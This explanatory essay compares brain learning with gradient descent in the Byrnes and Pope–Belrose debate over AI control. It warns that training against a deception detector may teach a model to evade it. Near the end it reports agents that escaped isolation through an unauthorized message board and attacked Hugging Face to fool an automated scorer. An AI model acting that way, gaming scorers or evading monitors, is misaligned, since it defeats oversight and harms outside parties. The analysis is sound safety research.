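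Fine-tuning can change behaviour without changing much of the network. One model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters, while all its other weights stayed the same. But gradient descent can also ruin old abilities quickly when new training uses the same connections, an effect called catastrophic interference. Even then, the network may relearn the old task faster than a new network would learn it, so failing at the task doesn't prove that nothing of the ability is left.

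Pope and Belrose are right that gradient descent can dismantle a plan that affects behaviour or shares heavily used circuitry, but wrong if they mean that it reliably finds every hidden plan. People do keep secret desires, as Byrnes says, but that doesn't show that their brains learn more crudely than an artificial network.

### An experiment that could tell the rules apart

A crude broadcast and a precise gradient have different effects on neurons that are active during a disappointment but didn't cause it. The interface from the MIT experiment could create this situation.

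1. A mouse learns to turn the stripes to the target by activating two groups of neurons, X and Y, and earns sugar water for it.
2. The computer then stops counting Y. Activity in X still turns the stripes, but reaching the target no longer brings sugar water.
3. The researchers analyse trials in which X and Y were about equally active, and track the strength of the synapses onto both groups.
4. Finally, they restore the original rule, to see how much of the old behaviour returns.

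If the brain learns from a broadcast signal, the inputs to X and Y should weaken by similar amounts. If each neuron receives something close to its own gradient, the inputs to X should weaken much more, provided that Y doesn't influence X through the brain's own wiring. The researchers would have to check for that, perhaps by stimulating Y and recording X. The old behaviour might return in the last step under either rule, so its return alone wouldn't show which rule the brain uses.

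The mice might also learn about the missing water without changing these cortical synapses. To test motives more directly, researchers would need to repeat the experiment in circuits that make a reward attractive, such as those in the striatum. The MIT results give a reason to doubt that Y would remain completely unchanged in the cortex, because neurons that the computer didn't use showed much the same dendritic signals as the neurons they usually fired with.

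## What white-box access amounts to in a brain, and what follows for AI

Byrnes wishes everyone would stop using the terms "black box" and "white box". In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he recalls arguing about them with Belrose and concludes that different fields use them differently. He offers two statements that he hopes both sides can accept. The first is that anyone who trains a language model can look at all its weights and perform gradient descent on them, which nobody could do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if the model reliably answers "apple", finding a satisfying explanation of why it doesn't answer "banana" might take decades of work.

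### Four kinds of control

The two-connection chain shows how these senses differ. Someone who can read the chain can see that w1 is 0.5 and w2 is 2, but may not know what the middle neuron represents. Someone who can change it can set w1 to 0.7 without changing w2. Someone who can compute each weight's effect on the loss knows that raising w1 lowers the loss four times as fast as raising w2.

None of these powers determines the target. If the target were 0 instead of 2, the gradient for w1 would be +2 instead of −2, and the same learning rate would lower w1 from 0.5 to 0.3. Anyone who wants to control a network therefore also needs some influence over its objective.

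| | Reading internal states | Changing chosen weights | Computing each weight's effect | Setting the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Every number, but few of their meanings | Any weight | Exactly, for any score that varies smoothly with the weights | Anything the developer can score |
| Parent | Only words, expressions and behaviour | None | None | Which behaviour to praise, but not what feels rewarding |
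| Reward system | A few signals, some of them learned | Recently active synapses across a region | Roughly at best | Applies innate drives without choosing them |
| Genome | None | Initial wiring and learning rules only | None | The innate drives, shaped by natural selection |

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose writes that developers have "full read-write access" to a network and can use backpropagation to improve its performance on any criterion they specify. The brain's reward system has far less access. It counts as "white box" mainly because it can change synapses directly, but it can't target them individually.

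If white-box access were what gives people empathy and parental feeling, these should be easier to instill in AI. But the objective might matter more than the access, and in humans that objective came from evolution.

### Concepts that form after birth

Genes can set an objective only in terms of things that gene-built circuits can detect. Alex Turner, who developed shard theory with Pope, explains why in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He asks the reader to imagine programmers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, and the programmers want to reward it according to how many trees it believes exist. But they have to write the reward before training begins, when nobody knows which parts of the network will encode the concept or how.

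Turner thinks, as shard theory assumes, that genes face the same obstacle with the cortex. He infers that they can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family, cheating on a partner or another person's higher status. They could build a detector for cute faces, because it could connect to the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye, which are in the same place in everyone.

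Learned concepts might end up in predictable places, which would let a fixed circuit find the concept of a person by its position relative to the visual areas. Turner replies that the cortex of someone born blind develops very different functional areas. A circuit tied to the usual location would miss the concept, and people born blind would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. He concludes that either no such circuit exists or it isn't an important cause of that concern. He gave a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

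If Turner is wrong, evolution has solved a problem that AI developers also face. Developers may or may not be able to copy the solution. He thinks it would be enormous news for alignment if they could.

His argument is strong against circuits that locate a concept by its position in the brain. But a circuit could also locate a concept by what it predicts. The neurons that represent "my friend is hurt" tend to be active just before or during a friend's cries, and a learning rule could use that timing without any information about where the neurons are.

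### How a fixed circuit could respond to a friend's pain

Fear is a familiar precedent for Byrnes's answer. DNA Learning Center's *A Brain Built for Fair Play* explains that unlearned fear depends on one part of the amygdala, while learned fear depends on an emotional memory stored in another part. An animal can learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock, even though no gene specifies which sound that will be.

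The same arrangement could let an innate circuit react to the thought of a friend in pain. The numbers here are invented.

1. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes starts with innate detectors in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to simple sights and sounds. Suppose one of them reacts to a sharp cry by producing a jolt of discomfort with a strength of 1.
2. Other neurons learn to predict the jolt from whatever is active in the girl's cortex. When her friend falls over and cries, two patterns are active, "my friend is hurt" and "my friend is here". When the friend plays happily, only "my friend is here" is active, and no jolt comes.
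3. Both patterns start with a weight of 0, and each error changes the weights of the active patterns by half its size. After three falls and three happy afternoons, taken in turn, "my friend is hurt" has a weight of 0.72 and "my friend is here" has 0.14. With more experience they approach 1 and 0.
4. The prediction travels to the innate circuit along a connection that genes can specify in advance, because its position doesn't depend on what the girl has learned.
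5. One evening she hears that her friend has broken an arm. She sees and hears nothing painful, but "my friend is hurt" becomes active, the predictor sends 0.72, and the innate circuit produces most of the usual discomfort.

If she then thinks of visiting with a present and imagines her friend cheering up, the discomfort falls. The improvement could reward the plan before she carries it out.

The innate circuit now has limited access to her thoughts, though it receives only one number and has no representation of friends or arms. Ordinary learning would soon weaken that access. No cry followed the news that evening, so the prediction was wrong by 0.72, and an ordinary update would halve the weight to 0.36. A few more such evenings would bring it close to zero. To explain how the access lasts, Byrnes needs his suggestion that the predictor stops learning when nobody is physically present.

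So far the circuit explains only why she would feel uncomfortable, and she might just find the crying annoying. To explain concern, Byrnes proposes "transient empathetic simulations", which are quick, involuntary echoes of another person's feelings. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says that they play a part in antisocial emotions as well as kind ones. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes what might determine which kind results. Under "Sympathy Reward", a friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, while the reverse is true for an enemy. An innate circuit that detected that another child was hurt would therefore also need some signal of whether that child was a friend.

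Byrnes presents this circuit as a hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. A commenter on Turner's essay argues that newer brain areas learn partly by predicting signals from the body, which ties them to older circuits from the start. As evidence, the commenter notes that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off bodily fear. Turner agrees that he should have discussed this possibility, but asks what evidence there is that genes have access to abstract concepts.

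The experiments on human fear help answer him, since volunteers startled more at a cue as soon as they heard that an unpleasant stimulus would return. Thoughts learned through language can evidently influence old emotional circuits when something like pain has trained the link. It is harder to see what could train a link for many other items on Turner's list. A friend's pain comes with cries and facial expressions, but no innate reaction reliably accompanies a sunk cost, which is money or effort a person can't recover. Turner may therefore be right about most of his list even if Byrnes is right about compassion.

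### Rewarding a thought without corrupting it

If Byrnes is right, human brains use what he calls interpretability-in-the-loop training, in which a system reads a network's internal state and uses the reading to help set the reward. Many AI safety researchers consider this dangerous. Suppose developers train a language model against a detector of deceptive thoughts. The gradient can lower the detector's reading by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the detector misses it. In the second case, the developers may lose their best way of finding out what the model is doing. Byrnes agrees with this warning for language models.

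*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that the brain avoids the most obvious form of the problem because reward updates desires and prediction updates beliefs. Reward can make the girl care less that her brother is sad, but it can't directly make her believe that he is happy.

An exact gradient through her whole brain could improve the score for keeping the sweets by weakening the belief as well as the desire. On Byrnes's account, the reward system can read her beliefs reliably partly because it can't rewrite them. Being able to change them would make its readings less reliable, so the brain's method isn't simply a weaker version of backpropagation.

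This protection isn't complete. In a correction dated 13 February 2026, Byrnes describes an indirect way around it that the girl could also take. If she happens to eat the sweets behind the shed, where nothing reminds her of her brother, she feels no pang and enjoys them more. Reward then strengthens the habit of eating them there. Her beliefs about her brother are still accurate, but she has learned to avoid thinking of him while she eats the sweets. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that people often "decide", without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, partly according to which feels better.

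Byrnes's argument also depends on reward not training the circuits that represent other people's feelings. The experiment by Liebana and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because their model of the mice needed reward errors to train a layer representing the cortex. If reward errors also train the parts of a child's cortex that recognize disappointment in others, they could slowly make her worse at recognizing it. The evidence from mice is indirect and concerns striped patterns, so it doesn't show whether this happens in people. But a finding that reward trains the cortex very precisely would support Belrose's picture of the reward system and weaken Byrnes's explanation of how compassion survives.

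### Are simple signals enough?

People have similar motives, and Belrose infers from this that simple reward signals could align an AI at or above human level. She thinks developers may already have an advantage over evolution, because they use learned reward functions that are much too sophisticated to fit in a genome.

People have similar motives, which is good evidence that human reward signals work reliably in human brains. It is much weaker evidence that other simple signals would work too, because nearly everyone inherits much the same reward signals.

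A signal can also be simple to write down but hard to find. If designing a drive took 100 yes-or-no choices, the design would fit in 13 bytes, but there would be about 10³⁰ possible designs. Evolution didn't have to try them all, since it could build on partial successes, but it had hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals. Some people grow up callous despite an ordinary upbringing, which suggests that modest changes to the design can matter, though their brains may differ in other ways too.

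Developers can also search, in some respects faster. They can train a model, test it, reset its memory and repeat the experiment under controlled conditions. Belrose puts great weight on this kind of feedback. It lets developers select for whatever they can measure, which helps if good behaviour in tests is a reliable sign of good behaviour elsewhere.

Byrnes's own attempts to design a drive show how a plausible one could fail. He thinks Sympathy Reward alone would lead a powerful AI to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. In people, Approval Reward counteracts this by making them enjoy the approval of those they admire, which leads them to follow norms, respect other people's preferences and take pride in their honesty. He finds the combined effects of the two drives even harder to predict. These are thought experiments, not findings, but they describe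 two simple signals that might each go wrong without the other.

Human drives also developed among beings of roughly equal power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist argue about whether this matters. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says that an AI far more capable than people would have no reason to expect to get caught, so the same drive might not restrain it. The optimist replies that people also want to deserve the admiration of figures who can't catch them, such as a cartoon character. Byrnes reports going back and forth on the question for a long time. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* treats Approval Reward, which some future AIs might lack, as a possible explanation for human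 decency.

Belrose's point about sophisticated reward functions raises a different problem. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Byrnes says this reward approximates adults' preferences and has little to do with innate drives. For instance, he thinks the innate basis of laughter is an odd combination of hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, which is nothing like an adult's sense of humour. Training on adult preferences might work better than copying drives, but the success of human drives is little evidence that it will.

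Humans show that some combination of reward signals, learning rules and upbringing can give an intelligent system a lasting concern for others. This counts against the view that it is impossible, but not against the view that most combinations would fail.

### An exact gradient for the wrong objective

Even a perfect gradient only gives the direction that improves the score developers have chosen. If they train a model on 1,000 tasks in which they can see everything it does, the objectives "be honest" and "look honest to the developers" produce the same score on every task, and so the same gradient. To tell the objectives apart, the developers would need tasks on which the two lead to different behaviour, and a way to recognize the honest answer.

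AI developers don't necessarily need a written definition of honesty. They can supply examples or ratings, which may capture more than anyone could put into a formula. They also have another advantage over parents because they control training. They can set up thousands of situations to find out which objective a model has learned, then use exact gradients to correct the mistakes they find. But examples and ratings convey only what the people who supply them can recognize, and the hardest cases for a very capable AI may be those in which nobody can tell a good answer from one that is only convincing.

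Reading the model's internal state might help with those cases. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* calls access to the weights a reason for hope, but says that having them is still very far from understanding what goes on inside, and that progress toward that understanding is slow.

An incident in July 2026 shows that developers can have full access to a model's weights and still get behaviour they don't want. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, some of which had accidentally received impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated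 scorer worked so they could fool it. In their written reasoning, they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the cheating research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". A passage quoted in the discussion of the report describes one agent that refused to take part.

The incident is strong evidence that training by backpropagation doesn't reliably remove unwanted aims, but it doesn't show where these aims came from. If cheating had sometimes earned a high score in training, exact gradients would have strengthened it efficiently. Alternatively, the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks and deceived the scorer as a means to that end, as a reader suggests in the discussion of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine earlier incidents from training.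 METR, the research organization where two of the three investigators work, wants future investigators to check whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Belrose expects an AI to acquire the "obvious values" that an observer would attribute to it during training. If these models were already cheating in training, her prediction could be right, although the values would be bad. If they seemed honest throughout training, the incident would count against her prediction. Either way, the incident would not show that a cruder, more brain-like learning rule would have done better.

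### Which AI systems does the argument cover?

Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose should disavow their essay if the most powerful future AI turns out to be trained very differently from today's language models. In his view, they would then need new arguments to show that such an AI was easy to control, though he doesn't claim it would necessarily be hard. He has in mind brain-like systems that learn from reward, plan with a model of the world and keep changing their weights as they think.

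He gives several reasons why the essay wouldn't apply to them. A person can lie in bed and have an important new idea about string theory, so controlling what a brain-like AI sees and hears may not control what it learns. Experiments would also be harder to repeat on a system that changes whenever it reads the news. And he thinks a brain-like system, like a child, would imitate people only if it had some reason to want to.

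In the discussion of *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Belrose denies that her arguments depend on AI resembling a language model, and says they cover any white-box optimization. She says developers could include continued learning in their experiments and watch what happens to the AI in different environments. She accepts that such learning is less stable, but argues that the instability harms an AI's abilities as well as its alignment, so anyone who thinks it is a special danger would need to explain why it would harm alignment much more and why developers wouldn't notice.

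She is largely right about access. A brain-like AI would still run on a computer, so its developers could copy it, read and change its weights, and calculate gradients for most of its parts. They could also save a copy before each experiment and restore it afterwards, which would remove much of Byrnes's worry about repeating experiments.

But this access wouldn't supply an objective. Language models get much of theirs from human writing, which contains many examples of people being helpful, honest and kind, and of the opposite. Later training only has to strengthen some of these tendencies and weaken others. The programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write a reward function that gives it a reason to care about people in the first place. Byrnes, who has worked on this problem for years, still considers it unsolved.
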